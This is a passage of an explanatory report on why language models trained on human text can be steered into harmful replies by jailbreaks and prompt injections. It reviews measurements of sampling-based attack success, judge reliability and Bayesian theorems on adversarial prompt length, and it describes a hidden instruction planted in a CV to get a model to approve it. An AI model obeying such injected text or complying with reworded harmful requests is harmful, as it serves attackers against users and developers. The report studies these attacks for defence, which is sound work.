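# How Training on Human Text Shapes Language Models' Responses to Adversarial Prompts

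## What does a language model learn from human text, and what is a response distribution?

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers train them first on a very large body of mostly human writing, then on examples and ratings of good answers. The later training also teaches the models to decline some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Users and researchers have found many ways to reword a declined request so that the model answers it, and researchers have published many studies of how often this happens and why. Part of the explanation is that, in the first phase of training, a model learns which replies tend to follow which words, speakers and situations.

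### Predicting the next token

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks drawn from a fixed list. In pretraining, the first and largest training phase, the training program shows the model a stretch of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next, and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make that token a little more probable. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct one. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily.

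Probabilities for single tokens also fix the probability of a whole reply. By the chain rule, a reply with tokens y₁ to yₙ has the probability

p(reply | prompt) = p(y₁ | prompt) × p(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | prompt, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

If the three tokens of a short reply have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the reply has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. To generate a reply, the program draws one token, appends it to the text, computes the probabilities for the next token, and repeats. The resulting sequence is the reply's trajectory.

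To predict human text well, a model must learn how people answer, argue, refuse and defer, as well as grammar. If a beginner on a gardening forum asks why a tomato plant's leaves have turned yellow, the next post will probably offer a diagnosis or ask about watering, and the one after it may well disagree. In a story where a man asks a librarian which books his neighbour has borrowed, the most likely continuation is a polite refusal with a reason, but that becomes less likely if the man is a police officer with a warrant. A letter that opens "Your Excellency" will continue in a more formal register than a text message that opens "hey". A model that has not learned these patterns will predict such text poorly and be penalised for it in training.

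Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make the same point in *The Persona Selection Model* with a story that a pretrained model completed. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. Continuing the story sensibly requires some representation of what each of them believes and wants. Marks and colleagues use the term "personas" for the characters that a model can simulate in this way.

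### From base model to assistant

A base model has been pretrained but not trained further as an assistant. It continues documents, and a question is only one way a document can begin. In the University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), the base version of Ministral-3-8B, a small open model, was asked to list three causes of the First World War. It produced a page from a homework-help site, with user names, ID numbers and timestamps, but no causes.

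Formatting alone can make a base model behave somewhat like an assistant. If the input looks like a transcript between a user and a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is a helpful answer. Marks and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment that did this by putting fourteen sample conversations before the user's question.

Post-training makes the behaviour dependable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard pipeline. Developers first fine-tune the base model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. People then rank or compare several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually subtracting from the score a penalty that grows as the language model's probabilities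 move away from those of a reference model. This penalty keeps the assistant close to a distribution that earlier training produced.

Pretraining uses far more text than post-training. For the open model Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 45 billion tokens of post-training text, a ratio of about 130 to one. Post-training works directly on the replies that users see, so this ratio does not measure each phase's influence.

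Language models learn to refuse in both pretraining and post-training. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while the chat versions refused 90% and 3%. Recent pretraining data contains chatbot transcripts, so the base models may have been reproducing ChatGPT's refusals. In the comments, one of the post's authors reports an informal check on Pythia 12B, whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT. It refused 13% of harmful requests. When a short introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant preceded the request, it refused all of them, though often clumsily. Pythia 12B is a weak model that often produced nonsense, but together the results suggest that ordinary human writing contains enough refusals for a model to learn to refuse, and that post-training then makes refusals much more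 frequent.

### The response distribution

A model's response distribution for a prompt is the set of probabilities it gives to all possible replies. A user normally sees one reply sampled from this distribution. Some recent models write out their reasoning before replying. For these models, the probability of a reply is its average probability across all the reasoning passages that could precede it, weighted by how likely the model is to write each passage.

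A setting called temperature controls how the program draws each token. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If a first token has probability 0.9 and its only alternative has 0.1, the split becomes roughly 99 to 1 at T = 0.5 and 75 to 25 at T = 2. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

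Refusals produced by greedy decoding tend to look alike. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found that 87 of the open model Qwen2.5's 91 greedy refusals to harmful prompts began with the same four words of apology. On prompts that the models had refused under greedy decoding, 43% of samples at temperature 2 diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those samples matched no known refusal phrase, and the rest refused in other words.

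More ordinary settings produce variation too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models flipped between refusing and complying on an identical prompt at an average rate of 19.4% at temperature 1, and 7.8% even at temperature 0, where in principle every run should give the same reply. A test with one reply per prompt misclassified 7.6% of the prompts.

### Refusal as a rate

"The model refuses this request" is therefore a statement about how often it refuses. Suppose a forbidden reply has a 1% chance on each try. The chance that it never appears in 100 independent tries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that it appears at least once is

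1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this effect on five open models. They sent each of 313 harmful requests in its original wording, once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one reply an automated judge scored as harmful.

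| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have the same rate when each gives one reply, but their rates end up ten points apart when each gives more. Both models are small, and their rates do not carry over to the strongest current assistants, but the same arithmetic applies to them. At a million queries a day, a harmful reply with a one-in-a-million chance occurs about once a day on average.

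Finding such rare replies by brute-force sampling is slow. Angell and colleagues instead sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful replies more often, then weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) build a tree of possible continuations and compute the probability that generation reaches a harmful one within a set length. They point out that a model can refuse in one sample and still have a substantial probability of producing a harmful continuation.

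The repeated-sampling formula needs independent tries and a fixed p. Fresh samples of one unchanged prompt meet both conditions, but an average success rate over many requests can't be used as p, because the rate can differ between requests. For example, suppose 100 requests have an average success rate of 1%. If each has a 1% chance per try, about 63 of them will succeed at least once in 100 tries. If one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, only that one will succeed, no matter how many tries each gets.

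Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this difference in two Llama 2 chat models. They drew 49 replies to each of 100 prompts under each of 49 sampling settings. The average success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. Higher temperature made success less likely on many prompts, but it also raised the chance of success on more prompts from practically zero to a small amount, and a small chance per reply becomes a fairly large chance of at least one success in 49 replies.

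Published comparisons can go wrong in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The paper used the best of 392 replies per request for its own method but only one reply per request for the rival. If each try has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 tries will succeed 98% of the time.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and wording

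An adversarial prompt is a prompt written to get a response that the developer trained the model not to give. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the user prompts the model directly to get around restrictions on its output. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants text in a web page, email or other resource that the model later processes, and the victim is often the user. The vocabulary is not settled, and NIST's category of direct prompt injection, in which the user's instructions override the developer's, overlaps with jailbreaking. In this report, "jailbreak" means a user's attempt to get a forbidden reply, and "prompt injection" means outside text presented as an instruction.

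In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a company that uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by passing commands and data separately, so that the database never runs data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from that sequence. David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate this weakness and should limit what a model can do if it follows a hidden instruction.

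Jailbreaks depend on the distinction between a request, which is what the user asks for, and its wording, which is how they ask for it, including framing, style, language and layout. Someone can ask how to descale a kettle in a blunt question, in Welsh, or through a character in a play. The request stays the same, but the response distribution changes because the model conditions on every token of the prompt. Angell and colleagues found that even non-adversarial rewrites of a query shifted the probability of a harmful reply by multiple orders of magnitude. A refusal rate measured with one wording of a request therefore may not hold for another.

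### How studies score compliance

The compliance rate is the share of sampled replies that give what the user asked for. Papers on jailbreaks more often report an attack success rate, which is usually the share of requests for which at least one sampled reply complies. Both measures require someone to decide which replies count as compliant.

The crudest rule searches the reply for stock phrases of refusal and counts everything else as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, proposed a stricter one, which is still in wide use. A judge model marks whether the reply refuses and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5 and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

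score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A refusal scores zero, as does a reply that agrees to help but says nothing useful. To test this scoring rule, Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated success by 0.48 on average, and its ranking of jailbreak methods correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39). The StrongREJECT score was off by 0.01 on average, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human one. They think phrase matching overstates success because jailbreaks that get past refusal training also tend to make the model less capable, so many replies that look like successes contain nothing useful.

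In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how much a measured success rate can depend on the scoring rule. They translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little training text and tried them on three models. Phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, a trained classifier 62.7%, and a judge model following the StrongREJECT instructions 2.7%. One model's replies explain much of the gap, because 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English. But for prompts that wrapped the request in layered fiction, the StrongREJECT judge gave a rate of 37.3% and the classifier gave zero. Without human labels, there is no way to tell from the study which was right.

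Some of the disagreement is about what counts as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses a five-level human scale running from explicit refusal to full compliance, and counts level 3 (partial compliance) and above as harmful. The scale measures willingness, so instructions that would fail in practice still count. A vague, useless attempt to help can count as harmful on this scale but score near zero on StrongREJECT. Four automated judges, tested against 6,642 human labels, did only slightly better than chance on average. The test was hard because people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so it does not show that judges fail on plain refusals.

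Sampling more replies raises the chance of a judge error as well as the chance of a harmful reply. A judge that wrongly flags one refusal in a thousand would almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 refusals. The judge used for the table above cannot be wrong that often in general, since it flagged none of Olmo-3-7B's 10,000 replies on about 82% of the requests. Judge error could still explain part of the rise for the other models. Nguyen and colleagues sampled an older model, Llama 2-7B, 100 times on each of 50 unaltered requests. Every request succeeded at least once when judged by phrase matching, and half did when judged by the StrongREJECT instructions. The replies included incoherent or unrelated text.

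The choice of requests also matters, because a high compliance rate is weak evidence about safety when few of the requests are clearly forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activity that one benchmark treats as forbidden. They found that answering one would clearly break the provider's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

They also give a formula for the distortion that a judge introduces. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate for single replies will on average be

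TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose two models both truly comply half the time. A judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first model's replies will report 60%. If the same judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second model's replies, it will report 46%, although it is right 80% of the time on both. The same can happen between two wordings of one request put to one model, because a wording that changes the style or language of the replies can also change how often the judge is wrong.

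## How does a prompt change which learned pattern the model continues?

Pretraining text comes from many sources, such as encyclopedias, court reports, recipe sites, novels and forum threads. A continuation that is normal in one can be very unlikely in another. To predict the next token well, a model must therefore infer from the text so far what kind of document it is continuing. Many researchers describe prompting as giving the model evidence about which source the text comes from.

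### The prompt as evidence

In symbols, the account is

p(reply | prompt) = Σ p(reply | source, prompt) × p(source | prompt),

where the sum runs over all sources. A "source" can be a website, a genre, a single writer or a persona. Bayes' rule gives the weight of each one:

p(source | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | source) × p(source).

The last term is the prior, the probability of the source before the model processes any of the prompt. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability of the prompt's text given that source.

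Suppose a text so far reads "Leave it for ten minutes", and it comes from either a recipe (70% likely) or a first-aid leaflet (30%). If the next sentence mentions an oven 20% of the time in recipes and never in leaflets, the overall chance that it mentions one is 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. Adding an earlier sentence about greasing a tin raises the probability of a recipe to nearly 100% and the chance of an oven to nearly 20%, without changing the model's parameters.

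The formula describes the output of an ideal predictor of mixed text, and training on mixed text pushes a model towards that output. A model can approach it without containing a list of sources or carrying out the sum.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known version of this account. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the 2020 model GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although its developers never trained it specifically to learn from such lists. Xie and colleagues argue that the model recognises in the examples the usual order of a short biography, from name to nationality to occupation, and continues that pattern.

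The standard theorems about Bayesian learning do not cover this list, because it is improbable under every source. No biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues model each document as the output of a hidden Markov model, a generator that moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a token at each step. A "concept", which corresponds to a source, sets those probabilities. They prove that the model's top prediction becomes the best one possible as the number of examples grows, provided that the evidence within each example favoring the right concept over the others outweighs the error from the unnatural joins between examples. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join.

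They tested this on a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. Small networks trained on it learned in context, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and a vocabulary of 50, a transformer (the design behind current language models) with four layers reached 60% accuracy, and one with sixteen layers reached 85%. In-context learning failed when the training documents all came from one concept, and also when they contained every possible transition at random. So a model had to be trained on several coherent kinds of document before it could identify which kind a prompt came from.

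### Getting useful work from a base model

The same inference makes a base model usable. A bare question may lead to a page from a homework site, as it did with Ministral, because that question often appears on such pages. To get a particular output, a user can write the kind of text that the output would normally follow. Someone who wants a sentence translated into French can write three other English sentences, each followed by its French version, and then the sentence to be translated. Few documents that begin like that continue with anything other than the French. The model already learned French in pretraining, and the examples make other continuations unlikely.

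A description of the situation can also change which pattern the model continues, even without examples. If the input begins "Minutes of the parish council, 4 March" and lists those present, a base model will probably continue with numbered items in formal prose. The fourteen sample conversations that turned a base model into a rough assistant also worked this way. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) cites the same line of work as evidence that a helpful, honest and harmless prompt can make a model less toxic without further training.

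Adding a few examples to a prompt can also make a model do worse than it would with none. Xie and colleagues found this in some of their synthetic settings, where the model recovered only as the number of examples grew. They suggest that the prompt's unusual layout interfered with the model's predictions at first.

### How much context does it take?

Nothing in the inference itself favors the sources a developer likes. Even if a developer has made some source of replies rare, the right context can still make it probable. The odds of a source given some text are its prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of each new sentence, which is how many times more probable the sentence is under that source than under the alternative.

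Suppose an unwanted source has a prior of 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999, and each sentence of context favours it 2 to 1. Ten sentences multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, raising them to 1,024 to 999, a probability of about 51%. The table also shows a source with a prior of 1 in a million.

| Sentences of context | Prior of 1 in 1,000 | Prior of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
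| 5 | 3.1% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 97% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 51% |
| 25 | over 99.99% | 97% |

If each sentence of the prompt favours a source by a likelihood ratio r, a source with prior probability α passes 50% after about log(1/α) / log r sentences. The number of sentences needed grows with the logarithm of the source's rarity, so at a ratio of 2 to 1, making the source a thousand times rarer adds only about ten sentences. At 10 to 1, three sentences would be enough for a prior of one in a thousand, and six for one in a million.

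The change is also abrupt. For the rarer source, the first ten sentences raise the probability only to 0.1%, but the next fifteen raise it to 97%. Someone testing the model with ten-sentence prompts would see almost no effect.

Real sentences vary more than this. A sentence that is equally likely under both sources doesn't change the odds of the unwanted source, one that fits the wanted source better lowers them, and one that repeats an earlier point changes them little.

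### Behavior Expectation Bounds

Wolf and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem, within a framework that they call Behavior Expectation Bounds. They take one kind of behaviour, such as politeness, and assume a function that scores any sentence on it from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence it writes. They then write the model's distribution over whole texts as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

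P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Three numbers describe the mixture:

- α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt.
- β measures how strongly text distinguishes the components. In text that the bad component writes, the average of log(P₋/P₊) for each new sentence must exceed β, however much text came before.
- γ is a negative number that caps the bad component's score. Its average score must be γ or lower after every possible prompt.

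If α and β are both above zero, then for any ε > 0 there is a prompt of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. In other words, some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly as its bad component does.

With β = log 2, which matches sentences that favour the bad component 2 to 1, and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 15 sentences for a prior of 1 in 1,000 and 25 for 1 in a million. Both are about five sentences longer than the break-even points in the table, because the theorem requires the bad component to have nearly all the weight. Rarity can matter less than distinctiveness. If a behaviour has a prior of 1 in a million but each sentence favours it 100 to 1, the bound is under four sentences.

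Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to some common safeguards. A fixed safety instruction at the start of the input lengthens the adversarial prompt needed, roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. A filter that generates n replies and shows the best-behaved one adds (log n)/β sentences, or four sentences for sixteen replies in the 2-to-1 case. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good component, so the user needs more text than in a single prompt.

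They also tested Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from 2023. No one can extract the true bad component from a model, so they used a stand-in, a copy of the model trained to show the bad side of a trait such as agreeableness. As the prompt filled with text typical of the stand-in, the chat model's predictions converged on the stand-in's. From the early part of the curve, they estimated log(1/α)/β at about three sentences, close to the prompt length at which the model's behaviour changed. A standard safety instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. The tests used statements about personality and opinion, so the result does not carry over directly to requests for dangerous instructions.

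Wolf and colleagues estimated β to be five times larger for the chat model than for the pretrained model. Post-training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour, and the second effect would shorten the prompt needed to bring it back. They leave this as a conjecture.

### Splitting the prompt into query and concept

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, divide the prompt instead of the model. A prompt consists of a concept, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and a query, which is the instruction around it, such as "Tell me how to". The concept is roughly the request and the query roughly the wording. (Xie and colleagues use "concept" for something else, the source of a text.)

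Su and colleagues make two main assumptions. The first is that the concept alone determines which replies are possible, while the query changes only how probable each one is. If a query changed which replies are possible, it would, by their definition, contain part of the concept. The second is that harmful replies learned in pretraining remain in the model's distribution after alignment, meaning post-training for safety.

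They support the second assumption with the penalty in reward training that keeps the model close to a reference model. If r is a reply's reward and λ the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

p(reply | prompt) ∝ p_ref(reply | prompt) × exp(r/λ).

If a harmful reply scores 5 points lower than a refusal and λ is 0.5, training divides the harmful reply's odds relative to the refusal by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, but no finite reward reduces its probability to zero.

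A standard language model gives every token some positive probability, so every finite reply is possible under plain sampling. Saying that a harmful reply is possible is therefore a weak claim on its own. In practice, its probability matters. Su and colleagues count a wording as a jailbreak if the total probability of harmful replies is at least some threshold p. If that probability is exactly p, it takes 1/p tries on average to get a harmful reply.

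Their theorem concerns an adversary who can change the query but not the concept, and whose changes can move the response distribution by at most a distance ε towards the harmful region. Such an adversary finds a jailbreak with a probability of at least

1 − γₛ × (1 − Φ(a_ε)).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a_ε grows with ε and with the share of possible replies that are harmful. The factor γₛ, unrelated to Wolf and colleagues' γ, measures how heavily training concentrates models in the part of the safe region that the adversary cannot move them out of. The bound is close to 1 when many possible replies are harmful and γₛ is moderate. If training reliably produces models deep inside the safe region, γₛ becomes very large, the bound falls below zero, and the theorem no longer gives the adversary any guarantee.

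The theorem also takes ε as given. Experiments are needed to measure how far a change of wording can move a model's replies, and the results may differ between models and between requests.

Su and colleagues applied their argument about the penalty by giving the reference model an extra safety instruction for harmful requests, so that the penalty no longer pulled the model back towards harmful replies. The average success rate of a set of known attacks fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one benchmark and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. The drop fits their explanation, although most of the attacks' success remained.

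### Do models weigh evidence as Bayes' rule requires?

Wolf and colleagues' theorem and the 2-to-1 example both assume that a model combines evidence correctly, but experiments show that models do so only roughly.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests a condition that any Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data does not matter. A model that has read the results of 50 patients in a drug trial can predict the next patient's result directly, or it can first invent results for several more patients and then predict. Invented results contain no new information, so the two predictions should agree on average. Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple synthetic data and found settings in which the two predictions differed on average. The predictions held steady over short invented sequences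 but drifted over longer ones.

The order of the context also matters. In Xie and colleagues' own synthetic test, rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) summarises *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) as arguing that models follow Bayes' rule only on average over the possible orders of the context.

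Filbry and colleagues asked models to state their beliefs and revise them as evidence arrived, in tasks such as playing twenty questions and classifying fictional proteins. Models that answered without reasoning first generally violated Bayes' rule. Models that reasoned and could run code did far better, matching exact answers where a formula existed and coming close where none did. This shows that current systems can do Bayesian calculations about an outside question. It is weaker evidence about the implicit inference that changes how a model replies, because the model does not work through that inference explicitly.

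The closest measurements of that implicit inference come from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B growing numbers of sample answers in the voice of a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured how likely it was to answer the next question in the same voice. The log odds followed

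b + k × N^(1−d),

where b reflects the prior, N is the number of examples, k is the strength of the evidence and d is a discount for later examples. This formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour on data that had not been used to fit it.

In the 2-to-1 example, a discount of d = 0.5 makes evidence grow with the square root of N. If the first sentence still doubles the odds, ten doublings take 100 sentences and twenty take 400. The prompt length needed still grows slowly as the pattern gets rarer, but faster than logarithmically.

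Bigelow and colleagues also changed the prior separately, through activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal values while it runs. Within a moderate range, the vector shifted the log odds by the same amount regardless of the number of examples, as expected if the prior and the evidence are separate quantities that add together. A model steered towards a persona therefore needed fewer examples to adopt it. The formula describes averages over many prompts, so a single prompt can depart from it.

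A good fit does not prove that the model is Bayesian. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared a Bayesian formula with three others on seven chat models of between 1 and 405 billion parameters. The formulas' average errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, with the Bayesian formula at 0.163, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. In small synthetic models, the Bayesian formula did predict best when they fitted it to the first 5% of a curve and used it to forecast the rest. They say that their results are compatible with Bayesian inference but do not establish it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that Bayesian models are still worth using because they can help explain a system that only roughly follows them, and because the system's departures from them are also informative.

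The table above is therefore best read as showing the shape of the effect. The actual number of sentences has to come from measurement.

### Is a trained assistant still a mixture of sources?

Wolf and colleagues' strong assumption is that one component of the mixture stays bad after every possible prompt. Their equation is not a strong assumption by itself, because any distribution can be written as a mixture.

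If a model had exactly a 1% chance of writing a bad sentence next, whatever text came before, it would write ten in a row with probability 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, and the probability would keep falling towards zero for longer runs. A mixture whose bad component always wrote bad sentences would produce a run of any length with probability at least α. No positive α fits this model, so the theorem does not apply to it. For the theorem to apply, a model must have some chance of misbehaving, and bad text must also make further bad text more likely.

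An insulting letter usually goes on being insulting, and a base model learns this pattern from human writing. Post-training could weaken it. The formula for the ideal result of reward training does not show whether it does, because the formula reweights the base model's replies to each prompt separately. Training could make harmful replies equally rare after every prompt and still fit the formula.

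Real training also falls short of the formula. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the largest reward gain a model can achieve at a given distance from the base model, and estimates it using only samples from the base model. On a safety task and a summarisation task, picking the best of several samples came close to this limit, while three widely used training methods stayed well below it. Reaching the limit would not give certainty either. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) studies the limits that remain when post-training leaves every reply possible and developers surround the model with filters that have limited computing power.

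Arora and colleagues tested this more directly by pretraining small models on five synthetic sources and then training them further on only one. A little further training moved the fitted prior strongly towards the favoured source but changed the models' knowledge of the other four little. More training also reduced their ability to predict the other four. Larger models needed more training before the prior moved. Training instead on pairs of preferred and rejected texts changed the models' knowledge of all five sources.

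In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the chat version had a lower fitted prior for unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples in the prompt, the inferred weight of that behaviour still rose to its maximum. Post-training seems to have left much of the mixture of learned patterns in place in this model. However, the split into "prior" and "knowledge" depends on a Bayesian formula that fits no better than its rivals. The synthetic results also suggest that heavier post-training can change more than the prior, so the finding may not hold for much more heavily post-trained assistants.

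### User text as evidence about the assistant

Wolf and colleagues' theorem treats the whole prompt as text that one of the two components might have written. This is natural for a base model, because the prompt and the continuation belong to one document. In a chat, the user and the assistant write different parts, so a rude message from the user is good evidence that the user is rude but poor evidence that the assistant is.

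The user's manner is still some evidence about the source of the reply, at least in pretraining text. Rude questions on forums often come from threads where the answers are rude too, so a model trained on forums will assign a higher probability to a rude answer after a rude question. Post-training can weaken this link by rewarding the model for behaving the same way however the user writes. If each sentence from the user favoured the unwanted source by only 1.01 to 1, it would take about 700 sentences to raise that source's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 50%. If the ratio were exactly 1, no amount of user text would have any effect.

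The experiments on persona examples do not show how strong the link is in current assistants. Bigelow and colleagues used prompts containing sample exchanges with both sides filled in, so the model read text labelled as the assistant's own earlier answers. Those answers are much better evidence about the assistant than anything a user writes in their own voice.

An assistant can't ignore the user's text altogether, because it needs the text to work out the user's language, expertise and purpose. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) separates two errors that such a system cannot avoid. The first arises when the prompt has too little information to tell tasks apart, and the second when a safety rule excludes the reply the user wants. For the second error, the paper assumes that the system obeys its rule after every prompt and derives the resulting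 loss to the user. Wolf and colleagues' theorem concerns the opposite kind of system, and neither proof shows which kind a given training method produces.

A developer would want an assistant to treat the user's text as strong evidence about the task and almost none about the assistant's own character. This is mathematically possible, but one network infers both the task and the character from the same tokens, and it learned in pretraining that the two are related.

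### Existence and cost

We can prove that an adversarial prompt exists without learning much about how hard it is to find. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible twenty-token texts. If one in 10³⁰ of them worked, there would be 10⁷⁰ working prompts, but someone trying texts at random would almost certainly never find one.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves the even stronger-sounding result that a system with one adversarial prompt has infinitely many. If there were finitely many, adding harmless text to the longest would produce a longer one that still works, which is a contradiction. Because the proof only extends a prompt that already works, it doesn't make the first one any easier to find.

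Wolf and colleagues prove that a working adversarial prompt exists and, under an extra assumption about how much the evidence varies, that most long enough passages drawn from the bad component would work. Such passages are hard to get because users have no access to the component. Their stand-in for it was good enough for Llama 2, whose parameters are public. Their bound is an upper limit on the prompt length needed, so shorter prompts may work.

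Su and colleagues' threshold measures how much sampling is needed once a wording has been found, but not how much effort it takes to find one. Even how success grows with the number of repeated attempts is disputed, and *Escaping Alignment* (2026) rejects the power law that earlier work reported.

For a developer, how hard it is to find an adversarial prompt can matter more than whether one exists. A safeguard that raises the number of attempts needed from ten to ten million stops most people, even though the theorems proving that such prompts exist remain true.

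### If the knowledge is missing

If no component of the model behaves badly, α is zero, log(1/α) is infinite, and Wolf and colleagues' theorem does not apply. Xie and colleagues found a similar limit in a synthetic test, where a trained model failed to learn concepts in context if they were absent from its training data. Activation steering may also be limited in this way. Bigelow and colleagues note that no amount of steering will help if the model does not represent the concept at all.

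Su and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's average error on prompts about harmful concepts is at most its overall error divided by the share of such prompts in the training distribution. The guarantee therefore weakens as these prompts become rarer. The error runs from 0 (perfect imitation) to 1. If the overall error is 0.01 and the share is 10%, the error on harmful prompts is at most 0.1, so the model must imitate that text well. If the share is 0.1%, the bound is 10, which is no constraint because the error can't exceed 1. The model may still have learned the text, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

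Removing text from the training data therefore weakens both arguments, but it does not always stop a prompt from working, because models can also learn from the prompt itself. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, distinguish skill recognition, selecting a pattern learned in pretraining, from skill learning, picking up a new one from the context. Xie and colleagues' account covers only skill recognition. In one experiment that Mao and colleagues describe, networks trained on a small set of linear functions behaved as if they were choosing among those functions, while networks trained on a larger set could fit new linear functions from examples. The new functions had to be of the same general type as those in training, and most work of this kind uses networks of fewer than six layers trained for the purpose, so it is unclear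 how well large language models can learn new patterns from a prompt.

Models may also combine what remains after examples are deleted from their training text. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model could handle an unseen concept if it can separate a text's content from its form and combine them in a new way. A model that had never read a rude review of a museum could probably still write one by drawing on rude restaurant reviews and ordinary descriptions of museums. But it could not name the museum's architect if that name were missing from both its training text and the prompt. Deleting every example of a manner of writing is therefore unlikely to remove it from the model, while deleting a fact can work if the model cannot derive it from other knowledge and no user, document or search tool supplies it in the context.

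## Who does the model think is speaking?

A model has to infer what sort of character the assistant is, and a rude message from a user is poor evidence of that. It also has to infer who wrote each passage of its input, because a chat can mix text from the developer, the user, the assistant and outside documents. Writing style is evidence for both inferences, but it can mislead the model about either.

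### From simulators to the persona selection model

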